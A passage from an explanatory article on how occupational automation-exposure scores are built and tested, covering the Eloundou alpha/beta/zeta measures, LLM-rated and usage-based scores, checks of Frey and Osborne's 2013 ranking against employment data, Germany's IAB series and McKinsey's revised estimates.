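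Eloundou and colleagues combined the labels in three ways, where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label:

α = *E*₁

β = *E*₁ + 0.5 × *E*₂

ζ = *E*₁ + *E*₂

The α version counts only what the model can do alone. The main version, β, also gives half credit for what the model could do with software that companies still have to build, and ζ gives full credit, as if all that software existed.

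Survey researchers, who design and analyze opinion polls, had the highest β of any occupation according to the human raters. Their α was 75.0 percent and their β 84.4 percent. These figures fit an occupation of 16 tasks, with 12 labeled E1, three labeled E2 and one labeled E0:

α = 12/16 = 75.0 percent

β = (12 + 1.5)/16 = 84.4 percent

ζ = 15/16 = 93.8 percent

None of these is the share of the job that a machine could take over. If all 16 tasks take equally long and the model exactly halves the time for the 12 in E1, the whole job takes 37.5 percent less time, and a person still does part of every task.

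| Version | Share of all tasks, human raters | Share of all tasks, GPT-4 | Workers in occupations with at least half of tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 15 percent | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| β | 31 percent | 35 percent | 19 percent |
| ζ | 47 percent | 56 percent | 49 percent |

Under β, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. The technology is the same in every row of the table, but the last column rises from 3 to 49 percent because the rows give different weights to E2 tasks. The 47 percent in the table is unrelated to the 47 percent of 2013, which was a share of jobs.

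### Human raters and GPT-4

The human raters were the authors, who labeled activities that clearly required physical work, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. The raters knew language models well but came from few occupations. They mostly rated general activities without knowing which job each belonged to. One such activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier handing over money and an online merchant who never meets the customer. An early version of GPT-4, by contrast, was given the occupation for every task it rated.

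Humans and GPT-4 agreed on 81 percent of tasks about whether the model alone was enough (the E1 label). Because each gave that label to only about 15 percent of tasks, random labeling at the same rates would have produced about 75 percent agreement. The correlation between their ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was just 0.22. It was 0.65 for whether a model could help with or without extra software. The ratings are therefore a better guide to where language models might eventually be useful than to what the models of early 2023 could do alone.

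### How the ranking changed

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated how each score correlates with occupations' median wages. A negative number means that low-paid occupations tend to score higher.

| Score | Correlation with wages | Among the five highest-scoring occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | −0.56 | Data entry keyers, telemarketers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018 | −0.07 | Concierges, mechanical drafters |
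| Webb, 2020 | +0.27 | Marine engineers, physicists |
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | +0.54 | Genetic counselors, actuaries |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | +0.42 | Survey researchers, translators |
| ILO, 2023 | +0.28 | Data entry keyers, typists |

The ILO based its score on ChatGPT's ratings of the tasks in an international list of occupations. By this score, 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries had high automation potential, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income countries, where fewer people work in offices.

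Dishwashers are the clearest example of the reversal. The Oxford group labeled them automatable in 2013, but Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and short-order cooks. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and Javadian Sabet, 2026) uses a version of the Eloundou score in which average exposure ranges from 0.07 in construction and extraction to 0.74 in computer and mathematical occupations.

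Clerical jobs stayed near the top of the rankings. Data entry keyers were at the top in 2013 and again in the ILO's ranking ten years later. Accountants, who scored 0.94 in 2013, had a ζ of 100 percent in GPT-4's ratings. The main change was that professional jobs replaced manual jobs near the top, alongside clerical ones. McKinsey's estimates also shifted toward knowledge work.

Much of this reversal arises because the two studies asked different questions. The Oxford group considered any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, while Eloundou and colleagues considered language models and software built on them. The score of zero for dishwashers means that a chatbot cannot wash dishes, but a better dishwashing machine might still replace these workers. Both studies' scores could be right, so the difference between them is not strictly a revision.

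A score for language models may also measure little more than how much thinking and writing a job involves. Rai, in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three scores with simple indexes of cognitive and manual work. Rai concluded that the scores by Felten and by Eloundou and their colleagues are largely relabeled measures of cognitive work, but that Webb's is not. In studies that use the scores to explain changes in employment, the effects of anything else that affects desk jobs, such as remote work, could therefore look like effects of AI.

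### Which bottlenecks gave way

Perception and manipulation, one of the three bottlenecks that Frey and Osborne described in 2013, still protects manual jobs in the new scores. Creative intelligence, another of the three, weakened the most as a bottleneck. Writers and authors had a β of 82.5 percent in the human ratings, and graphic designers were among the occupations with the most varied ratings.

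The need for social intelligence was no longer a barrier to automating typed conversation, but it remained one for meetings in person. The protection of face-to-face work was partly built into the score, because raters were instructed to label a task E0 if it required a high degree of human interaction, such as a demonstration in person.

Frey and Osborne reconsidered their estimates in a 2023 paper, *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*. A decade earlier, they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low-risk. They now wrote that language models could produce essays "in astonishingly human-like fashion" and that image generators might replace designers.

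In a short statement titled *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, Frey and Osborne (2023) still did not expect mass automation from this technology. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, they argued that remote jobs had become easier to automate, while skill at communicating in person would become more valuable. They expected firms to keep a person checking the output, because language models produce false information, and to avoid using the models where mistakes are serious or irreversible. They thought creative jobs remained less prone to automation, but that creative workers might face more competition and lower pay as content became easier to make.

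The 2023 reappraisal keeps much of the 2013 conclusion but changes the reasons for it. The 2013 paper treated creative and social jobs as safe because machines could not do the work. The reappraisal attributes their safety largely to firms' reluctance to adopt models that make errors. That protection is easier to lose, since firms may become less cautious as models make fewer mistakes.

### Scores based on use

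Once millions of people were using chatbots, researchers could check which tasks they used them for. Microsoft's applicability score rates occupations from 0 to 1 based on about 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant, sampled in September 2024. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) introduced observed exposure, which combines records of Claude conversations with the 2023 ratings. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write the score of a task as a product of three factors:

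*r* = *u* × *f* × *a*

The first, *u*, is 1 if the task appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude and 0 otherwise. The second, *f*, is 1 if Eloundou and colleagues' β for the task is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The third, *a*, is between 0.5 and 1, and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude. The occupation's score is the average of *r* over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long each task takes.

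Because of *f*, a task that GPT-4 rated E0 in 2023 always scores zero, however often people now use Claude for it. The filter discards little at present, since only 3 percent of Claude use falls on E0 tasks, while 68 percent falls on E1 tasks. But observed exposure still depends on the 2023 ratings, so the filter could discard more use as models improve.

Judging by the 68 percent figure, the 2023 raters seem to have had a good sense of where people would use language models. But when Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks rated E1 or E2, the label predicted which ones had any recorded Claude use barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.54. Both results can be true because a small number of tasks, many probably in programming, account for most conversations.

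Matching conversations to tasks introduces another error. Yin and Ogut cite research in which more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were matched to the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that list it. A nurse who uses ChatGPT to edit an email can therefore add to the measured exposure of editors.

### Which users the platform attracts

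Yin and Ogut are mainly concerned about the unrepresentative mix of users. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 52 percent of use by businesses that connect to Claude through software, an even larger share than among consumers. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of US jobs but account for only 0.7 percent of conversations. When Yin and Ogut estimated the link between exposure and employment, the consumer and business data gave results with opposite signs, though both came from the same models.

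Between Anthropic's data releases of December 2024 and February 2026, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute this mainly to new kinds of users, who arrived with products such as the programming tool Claude Code. Claude also went through several versions in those 14 months, so better models may explain some of the movement.

Yin and Ogut corrected for the mix of users by reweighting observed exposure to match US employment. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries had been among the most exposed. After reweighting, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers took their place, and statistical assistants fell 340 ranks.

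This is a useful warning, but the new ranking has its own bias. The correction raises the scores of occupations that employ many people, and the three now ranked highest are all very large. The ranking is probably a better measure of the total amount of exposed work in an occupation than of how exposed a single cashier is. That total might be useful to someone planning a national retraining program, but not to a cashier deciding whether to change careers.

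### When a different model does the rating

Researchers who use the 2023 score usually take the version rated by GPT-4. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same tasks and rubric to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on as few as 57 percent of the labels. Average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3 to 51 percent.

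The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists' exposure at 10 percent, GPT-5 at just over 50 percent and Claude at 80 percent. Newer models may score jobs higher because their training data covers more recent AI, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 is also newer than GPT-4 and gave the lowest average of the three new models. The models also seem to interpret the question differently. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, apparently on the basis that AI could manage people, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low.

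In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such disagreements. They had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups, then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their job. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. But the models ranked the work similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Asking the same model again changed little, while switching to another version from the same company could change the ranking as much as switching to a different company's model.

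The ranking was more stable here than in the study by Yin and colleagues, perhaps partly because Henseke and colleagues let models split their answer across several labels, for instance 60 percent E1 and 40 percent E2. When they made one model choose a single label under the original 2023 rubric, its ranking correlated at only 0.57 with its earlier one. Broad activities such as "problem solving" contain both easy and hard parts, so forcing a single label can turn a small difference between ratings into a large one.

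Another index, from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), rates how well AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Three recent models produced reassuringly similar scores, with correlations of about 0.97, and all three ranked computer and mathematical occupations first and construction last.

The shift to office work does not depend on the choice of model. In Henseke and colleagues' data, managers and professionals were on average at the 69th percentile of exposure and the lowest-skilled group at the 14th, with little variation between models. A statement such as "38 percent of jobs are highly exposed" is much less reliable than this ranking, because another model might have put the share near zero. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because the models were probably all trained on the same research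 about which jobs are exposed. Henseke and colleagues note that averaging more models cannot remove an error that all of them share.

### Updating the 2023 assumptions

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) warns that researchers and policymakers still use the 2023 scores, sometimes without mentioning that those scores describe the language models of early 2023. Mouchel and colleagues rebuilt the score for the AI of 2026. They had seven openly available models label each task's exposure to a hypothetical system that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They gave each model recent news and research about the task and required it to break the task into steps before choosing a label.

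Most of the seven models gave the E1 label more often than GPT-4 had, as one would expect of more capable systems. But the new models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the class for exposure that depends on extra software or image systems, where GPT-4 had put 41 percent. The 2023 rubric had allowed any software that was "easy to imagine", which probably made that label too easy to give.

Whether exposure went up or down therefore depends on how much those tasks count toward the score. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The last column comes from a version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to fit records of Claude use.

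| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image systems | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that no data can settle the right amount of credit, because it is a choice about how far to count software that does not exist yet. The middle figure also depended on the prompt, rising from 39.0 million to 69.0 million without the background material and the instruction to break tasks into steps.

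The adjusted version changed the scores of some occupations substantially. The score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. The fall for court reporters is questionable, since software already transcribes speech well. The raters may have given more weight to the need for someone to be present in the courtroom.

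The gap in exposure between the best-paid and worst-paid workers is also wider in the new ratings. Average exposure among the best-paid fifth of workers was 2.8 times that of the worst-paid fifth in the 2023 ratings, and 3.9 times in the unadjusted 2026 ratings. Almost all of this change came from the worst-paid fifth, whose average exposure fell from 0.18 to 0.13, while the average for the best-paid fifth stayed at about 0.49.

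## 2019 to 2026: checking the 2013 ratings against employment

Most exposure scores are too recent to test over a long period, but Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores can now be compared with more than a decade of employment data. Researchers have used that data to examine whether occupations with high scores did worse than those with low scores, and whether job losses came anywhere near 47 percent. The two questions are separate because a ranking can be useful even if the losses are much smaller than people feared.

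### Scores and job growth from 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with Bureau of Labor Statistics employment figures for 701 of the 702 occupations. They gave large occupations more weight and fitted a straight line to growth between 2013 and 2018:

*g* = 13.0 − 6.6 × *p*

Here *g* is the percentage growth in an occupation's employment over the five years and *p* is its 2013 score. The line gives growth of 13.0 percent for an occupation with a score of 0 and 6.4 percent for one with a score of 1. The slope is in the expected direction, and chance would produce one this steep less than once in a hundred times. But the scores explain only 2.4 percent of the differences in growth between occupations. Personal care aides, for example, were in the high-risk group, and their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

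Coelli and Borland then asked whether the scores add anything to the 2003 distinction between routine and nonroutine work. Employment in routine information work, such as clerical and sales jobs, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three categories grew by 11 to 12 percent. When the equation included these categories, the slope for the scores shrank from −6.6 to −2.7, and a slope of −2.7 could easily be due to chance. The categories alone explained 8.2 percent of the differences in growth, and adding the scores raised this to 8.4 percent.

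The scores added so little because they largely repeat the older distinction between routine and nonroutine work. In 2013, 81 percent of jobs in routine information work were in high-risk occupations, compared with 12 percent of jobs in nonroutine information work. This counts against Frey and Osborne's argument that the older framework could not explain the effects of newer technology. It isn't conclusive, because the margin of error around the slope of −2.7 runs from about −8 to +3, so the scores may have had some value of their own that could not be detected in five years of data. The scores did no better when the comparison started in 2010 instead of 2013, explaining just 1 percent of the differences.

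Another of Coelli and Borland's results suggests that Frey and Osborne were right to treat dexterity as a barrier to automation, even though the 2013 scores did not reflect it. Coelli and Borland divided employment into thirds by how much perception and manipulation the work required. Occupations in the lowest third grew about 6 percentage points less than those in the middle third, as the theory predicts. Those in the highest third also grew less than those in the middle, but that difference may be due to chance.

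### Other tests of the ranking

In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, published a more dismissive assessment. ITIF's *Oops* reports a correlation of 0.26 between the risk scores and job losses from 2013 to 2021, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It contrasts insurance underwriters, who were at the top of the risk ranking but whose employment grew by 16.4 percent, with recreational therapists, who were at the bottom but whose employment fell by 8.9 percent. Two occupations prove little about the whole ranking, and employment has collapsed among telemarketers, who also had a top score. The correlation is better evidence, and it is consistent with Coelli and Borland's finding that the ranking was weak but not worthless.

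The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) found a larger difference between risky and safe jobs. It covers 38 occupation groups in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of the groups and by 18 percent in the other half. Workers in riskier groups also lost some job stability. For every 10 percentage points of extra risk, their time with their current employer fell by roughly a month over the seven years, after adjusting for age.

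The OECD comparison tests the 2013 scores only indirectly, because it used the OECD's own 2018 estimates. The OECD concluded that these were "good predictors" of employment growth, but it did not check whether a simple measure of routine work would have predicted growth equally well. Its averages also give every occupation group equal weight, whatever its size. There were large exceptions as well. Food preparation assistants, for example, had the highest risk of all 38 groups and the second-fastest growth.

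Employment totals can also hide displacement. If a firm dismisses ten clerks and hires ten others who know the new software, employment stays the same, but ten people have lost their jobs. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used records of unemployment benefits from every US state between 2010 and 2020. They defined an occupation's unemployment risk as

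*u* = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

where *B* is the number of people from that occupation who receive benefits and *W* is the number at work in it. With 5,000 recipients and 95,000 people at work, the risk is 5 percent. This risk was only weakly related to an occupation's share of employment. Among computer and mathematical workers in Nebraska, the two even rose together.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in unemployment risk, according to the 2023 preprint of *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, while the 2016 scores by Arntz and colleagues explained 10.7 percent. The 2016 scores built on the 2013 ones and probably did better because they also used workers' education and pay, which are related to unemployment for many reasons besides automation.

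The test is harsh in one respect, because the benefit records sort workers into broad groups. Telemarketers and fashion models, for instance, both count as sales workers. Averaging over these groups erases much of the detail in the 702 separate scores. Frank and colleagues found that all the exposure scores together explained far more than any single one, but a combination of many measures nearly always fits past data better than one alone.

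### Seventy occupations from 2019 to 2024

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the most recent test. The researchers followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024 and grouped them by their 2013 scores, using Frey and Osborne's cutoffs. They published the change for each occupation, so medians can be calculated alongside their averages.

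| Risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change | Range | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3 percent | −3.5 percent | −51 to +131 percent | +26 percent |
| Moderate | 18 | −6 percent | −7.5 percent | −45 to +29 percent | +21 percent |
| Low | 16 | +8 percent | +0.5 percent | −16 to +55 percent | +22 percent |

On average, the low-risk occupations did clearly better than the rest, but the averages count each occupation equally, and some of these occupations are tiny. The 131 percent increase was for models, an occupation with about 2,700 jobs in 2019, so it amounts to roughly 3,500 extra jobs. That gain counts for far more in the averages than the 7 percent loss among customer service representatives, an occupation in the moderate group that had about 3 million jobs and lost roughly 200,000.

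Weighting the occupations by employment would change even the overall direction. The simple average of the changes across all 70 occupations is a fall of about 1 percent, but Broady and colleagues also give total employment for nearly the same set of occupations, and that total grew by about 2 percent.

Excluding models, a small occupation, lowers the high-risk average from −3 to −6 percent, the same as the moderate group's. The surprising result that moderate-risk occupations did worse than high-risk ones therefore depends on that one occupation. The high-risk group's median is still 4 points higher, but this difference means little because the changes within each group vary so much. At most, the scores separated low-risk occupations from the rest.

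With so few occupations, the gap of about 11 points between the high-risk and low-risk averages could be chance. Half of the 16 low-risk occupations shrank, and a few large gains raised the group's average considerably, including 55 percent for prosthodontists, who had about 600 jobs in 2019. If the occupation of models is excluded, the gap widens to 14 points and is harder to attribute to chance.

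The choice of occupations is a bigger problem. Broady and colleagues took them from the 40 occupations with the highest Copilot applicability scores, which measure how well AI assists with the work, and the 40 with the lowest. The sample therefore combines office jobs where workers use AI heavily with manual jobs where they hardly use it, and leaves out everything in between. It omits accountants, bookkeepers, cashiers, waiters and retail salespeople, which include some of the largest high-risk occupations. A result for these 70 occupations may not hold for the other 632.

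Frey and Osborne also suggested that the highest-scoring jobs would be automated first. Among the 36 high-risk occupations in the table, the median decline in employment was 7.5 percent for those with scores of at least 0.90 and 2.5 percent for those with lower scores. This fits the suggestion, but each group contains only 18 occupations, and the higher-scoring group includes both telemarketers, whose employment fell 51 percent, and gas compressor operators, whose employment rose 49 percent.

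Pay rose the most, on average, in the high-risk occupations, which does not support the idea that their workers were losing ground. Models again distort the average, with a rise of 124 percent. Without them, the average rise in the high-risk group is 23 percent instead of 26, close to the other two groups. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Average pay can also rise because an occupation loses its worst-paid workers, as Broady and colleagues point out, so a rise does not show that the people who held these jobs in 2019 were better off.

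### Declines that began before 2013

Some of the trends that the scores correctly predicted had begun before 2013. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel 2022) lists the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018. The Oxford group had labeled eight of them automatable, including data entry keyers, file clerks and switchboard operators. None were among the 33 occupations the group had labeled safe.

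Many of these jobs were already disappearing when the group met. Someone who simply assumed that shrinking occupations would keep shrinking could have made many of the same predictions without thinking about machine learning. Telemarketers and switchboard operators had the two steepest declines in the Chicago study, but their employment had already fallen by 66 percent and 71 percent, respectively, between 1999 and 2018.

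An occupation can shrink for reasons other than the automation of its work. Telemarketing lost jobs, consistent with its high score, but the Bureau's researchers attribute the loss mostly to caller ID and to registries that let people refuse sales calls.

### How far losses were from 47 percent

None of the four main studies found losses anywhere near 47 percent. In three of them, employment in the supposedly threatened jobs grew.

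| Study | Period | Jobs at higher risk | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handel | 2008 to 2018 | +7.5 percent | +6.6 percent, all US jobs |
| OECD | 2012 to 2019 | +6 percent | +18 percent, safer half of occupation groups |
| Coelli and Borland | 2013 to 2018 | +7.4 percent | +10.9 percent, all other occupations |
| Broady and colleagues | 2019 to 2024 | −3 percent | +8 percent, low-risk occupations |

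Coelli and Borland's figure is the most useful here because it covers nearly all occupations and weights them by size. By 2018, employment in the high-risk occupations had grown by 7.4 percent. It would have fallen by a quarter if those occupations had been disappearing steadily over 20 years.

Handel examined 27 occupations that four well-known works on automation, including Frey and Osborne's, had used as examples of threatened jobs, rather than testing the 2013 scores themselves. The examples include surgeons and lawyers, whom Frey and Osborne had labeled safe. Employment in the 27 occupations grew slightly faster than total employment, but only because fast food workers and freight handlers together gained 1.6 million jobs. The remaining occupations grew by only about 3 percent, less than half the rate for all jobs. So the writers may have been right that many of these occupations would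 do relatively badly, even though there were no mass job losses.

Handel also calculated how unusual such losses would be. An economy that loses 47 percent of its jobs in 20 years loses 27 percent per decade, because 0.73 × 0.73 is about 0.53. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank by 25 percent or more per decade, and they had held 9 percent of all jobs in 1999. If the losses fell entirely on the high-risk occupations, those occupations would have to nearly disappear, which is rarer still. Only 21 of the 669 occupations Handel could track shrank by half or more per decade, and they had held 1 percent of jobs.

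Frey and Osborne's 2013 study claimed that machines would become able to do certain jobs, and job totals cannot show whether that was right. Critics sometimes use this kind of evidence to declare the study refuted. ITIF's article describes it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of jobs, and cites the 16 million jobs the US economy had added since 2013 against it. That growth refutes only this popular version of the claim.

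### The defense of technical feasibility

Frey and Osborne expected high-scoring occupations to be replaced "relatively soon", so it is fair to ask whether those occupations did worse than others, even though they said they were not forecasting employment. Taken literally, that disclaimer rules out testing the ranking as well as the 47 percent. Coelli and Borland accepted that many things besides technology affect employment, and asked only whether the scores were related to employment growth.

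The defense also means that falling employment in high-risk jobs is not evidence for the scores. Supporters who dismiss the growth in personal care aides as irrelevant cannot cite the collapse of telemarketing as a success.

The stronger part of the defense is that the forecast period is not over. The "decade or two" could run until 2030 or 2033, depending on the starting year. The employment data in these studies end in 2024 at the latest, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

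One earlier case gives some support for waiting. Handel found that employment of word processors and typists fell by 80 percent between 1999 and 2018, which he attributes to the continuing effects of the computer revolution that began in the early 1980s. A check after 13 years would have missed much of that decline. But the example also shows that "a decade or two" can be too short even for a technology that eventually replaces most of an occupation.

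High-risk jobs may have survived because little automation took place or because demand grew enough to keep people employed. Some evidence supports the first explanation. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) examined 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. Average automation did not change significantly, and changes in a job's automation did not predict changes in its pay or employment. Hanson warns in *Automation*, a summary of the study, that the experts' standards may have drifted. If people came to regard more automation as normal, the reports could have missed a large increase.

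Productivity data support the same conclusion. If machines had taken over a large share of the work while growing demand kept everyone employed, output per hour should have risen quickly, but ITIF notes that US productivity growth had been weak since 2013. The OECD gives demand a larger role, because countries with a higher automation risk in 2012 had faster productivity growth afterward and no slower employment growth. That pattern may have other causes, since some of the high-risk countries, such as Slovakia and Lithuania, were poorer and catching up with the rest.

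Neither explanation shows whether the technical judgments of 2013 were right. The Oxford group thought existing equipment could do all of a dishwasher's tasks, given enough data. In the Chicago study, employment of dishwashers fell by 8 percent between 2019 and 2024. The group could have been right and restaurants found people cheaper than machines, or the group could have been wrong. Finding out would require testing machines on the tasks, which the Oxford group did not do.

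The years to 2033 will test the ranking better, because language models could replace workers in some jobs that scored very low. Writers and authors scored 0.038 and editors 0.055, while roofers scored 0.90 and cement masons 0.94. If AI eliminates many writing jobs while roofers and masons keep theirs, total losses could move closer to 47 percent even as the 2013 ranking becomes less accurate.

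## 2013 to 2026: forecasters who repeated their own estimates

Frey and Osborne's group labeled its 70 occupations only once, in 2013, so its 47 percent estimate cannot show how a forecaster responds when machines improve. Other organizations have estimated much the same quantity several times. Some of their estimates changed because machines had become more capable, and others because the forecaster had changed the calculation or had started to count different workers or a different effect.

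### Germany's count of replaceable tasks

The most consistent series comes from the IAB, a German research institute. Every three years, its researchers estimate what share of each occupation's core tasks could be fully automated with the machines available at the time. This standard is stricter than that of Eloundou and colleagues, who count a task if AI could halve the time it takes.

Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus (2024), in *Consequences of technological change for the labour market*, published the latest results, which describe the technology of 2022. According to the full German text, IAB (2024), they began with a Federal Employment Agency database of about 4,600 occupations and more than 9,000 tasks. Experts decide which tasks are core to an occupation by reading training regulations and job advertisements, and they update the list every year. Three coders then go through the tasks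 separately and search for a machine or program that could do each one. They consider only whether it is technically possible, and ignore cost, law and ethics. An occupation's potential is

*p* = *r* / *k*

where *k* is the number of core tasks and *r* is the number that machines could do. The IAB doesn't know how much time each task takes, so all core tasks count equally. It calls the potential high if *p* is above 70 percent.

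| Technology of | Employees in high-potential occupations | Share of employees | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4.4 million | 15 percent | |
| 2016 | 7.9 million | 25 percent | +10 |
| 2019 | 11.3 million | 34 percent | +9 |
| 2022 | 13.0 million | 38 percent | +4 |

The 70 percent threshold resembles Frey and Osborne's, but theirs was a probability that a whole occupation could be automated. The German threshold applies to the share of an occupation's core tasks that machines could do. If an occupation has ten core tasks and a potential of 80 percent, machines could do eight of them and people would still have to do two. The German 38 percent and the US 47 percent therefore measure different things, and the OECD's 14 percent measures something different from both.

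The rise slowed to 4 points even though generative AI was arriving. One reason is that ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, but the 70 percent threshold probably matters more. In occupations that usually require at least four years of university, average potential rose by almost 10 points between 2019 and 2022, from 26 to 36 percent. This was the largest rise at any level of qualification, but few of these occupations can have crossed the threshold. In occupations that require vocational training, the average was already 58 percent in 2019, so a much smaller gain could carry many of them across.

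The headline figure of 13 million people leaves out some large changes in individual occupations. The automation potential of radio and television announcers rose from 14 to 43 percent, and that of journalists and writers from 20 to 40 percent, but both groups stayed below the threshold for being counted. Fashion designers crossed it, rising from 50 to 88 percent.

Manufacturing occupations still have the highest potential in Germany, unlike in most exposure scores since 2023, because the IAB's coders also consider robots.

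### Three causes of the German rise

The average potential of a whole workforce is

*P* = *e*₁*p*₁ + *e*₂*p*₂ + … + *e*ₙ*p*ₙ

where *e* is an occupation's share of employment. *P* rises if machines become able to do more of the listed tasks. It also rises if employers drop tasks that only people can do from a job, or if employment shifts toward occupations where *p* is already high.

Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026), in *Sachsen-Anhalt im Strukturwandel*, examined these causes in Saxony-Anhalt, a state in eastern Germany. Average potential there was 38.3 percent in 2013 and 53.1 percent under the 2022 ratings. If every occupation had kept its original share of employment, the average would have reached 54.6 percent. Changes in the employment mix therefore lowered it by 1.5 points, while newly replaceable tasks and changes in job content together raised it by 16.3 points. Kropp and colleagues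 don't give separate figures for tasks and job content, but conclude that newly replaceable tasks were the main cause.

Their example of dental technicians shows both at work. In 2013 the category contained two occupations. Ordinary dental technicians had seven core tasks, of which the coders considered only one replaceable, the making of wax models. Orthodontic technicians had four, again with one replaceable. The category's potential was the average of the two:

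(1/7 + 1/4) / 2 = 19.6 percent

By 2022 the coders considered six of the dental technician's seven tasks replaceable, all except work on implants. The agency had also dropped orthodontic technicians from the category and added dental laboratory assistants, whose four tasks were all replaceable:

(6/7 + 4/4) / 2 = 92.9 percent

The task list for ordinary dental technicians did not change, yet the automation potential of that occupation alone rose by 71 points. In this case, nearly all of the increase came from coders revising their view of what machines could do, and the change in membership added little.

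The automation potential for specialists who advise on computer applications fell from 52 to 28 percent, although machines had not become less capable. In 2013 the category contained two occupations, with potentials of 29 and 75 percent. By 2022 it contained five, mostly types of technical support, all with potentials between 27 and 30 percent. The potential for cemetery workers fell from 60 to 44 percent between 2019 and 2022 because trimming hedges and clearing snow had become core tasks.

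Grienberger and colleagues also attributed the rise since 2019 in Germany as a whole mainly to technology and less to changes in job content. The rise was concentrated in fewer than half of the occupations, since 2,234 of the 4,316 on the list in both years had exactly the same potential in 2022 as in 2019.

This makes the German series the best evidence that a forecaster raised an estimate because machines had improved. Its weakness is that the ratings depend on coders, who search for suitable machines but do not test them. The coders also give a task the same rating wherever it occurs, although packing, an example Kropp and colleagues mention, can mean something different in a sweet factory and in a port. Changing one rating can therefore change the estimates for many occupations. When the coders decided that generative AI had made programming replaceable, the automation potential of software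 developers rose by about 30 points, and the change also affected other highly qualified workers who write scripts at work.

The upward trend appears to break in 2024. Bachmann, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Technologischer Wandel und Löhne*, put 36 percent of German employees in high-potential occupations that year, two percentage points below the figure for 2022. Kropp and colleagues were still using the 2022 ratings in 2026, so the fall probably reflects a shift in employment rather than a lower estimate of what machines can do. That would match Saxony-Anhalt, where employment also shifted away from replaceable work.

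But not all replaceable work declined. Unskilled warehouse work in Saxony-Anhalt had an automation potential of 66 percent in 2013, yet by 2024 it had gained 5,700 jobs, one of the largest increases of any occupation in the state. Across all occupations there, automation potential had almost no relationship with job growth, but the IAB has found a modest negative relationship for Germany as a whole.

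### How one rating moved McKinsey's dates

The consultancy McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits when clients expect large effects. It began modeling automation in 2017 and revised its results in 2023. According to McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, the 2017 model implied that workers spent half of their time on activities that existing technology could automate, and the 2023 estimate was 60 to 70 percent. Each figure estimates what the technology of that year could automate across the world economy, so the second does not show that the first was wrong.

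One revision does point to an error. In 2017 McKinsey gave 2027 as the earliest year in which technology might understand natural language as well as the median person. In 2023 it changed that date to 2023. An event that arrives before a forecast's earliest date is a clearer miss than one that arrives before its midpoint, because the forecaster had ruled it out. McKinsey based both dates on expert assessments, not on a test that a machine passed in 2023, but GPT-4's results in school and university exams make the 2023 judgment plausible.

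This one capability had a large effect because of how the model works. Like the later model behind the 57 percent, it compares the abilities each work activity needs with those machines have. In simplified form, an activity becomes automatable in the year

*T* = the latest of *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ

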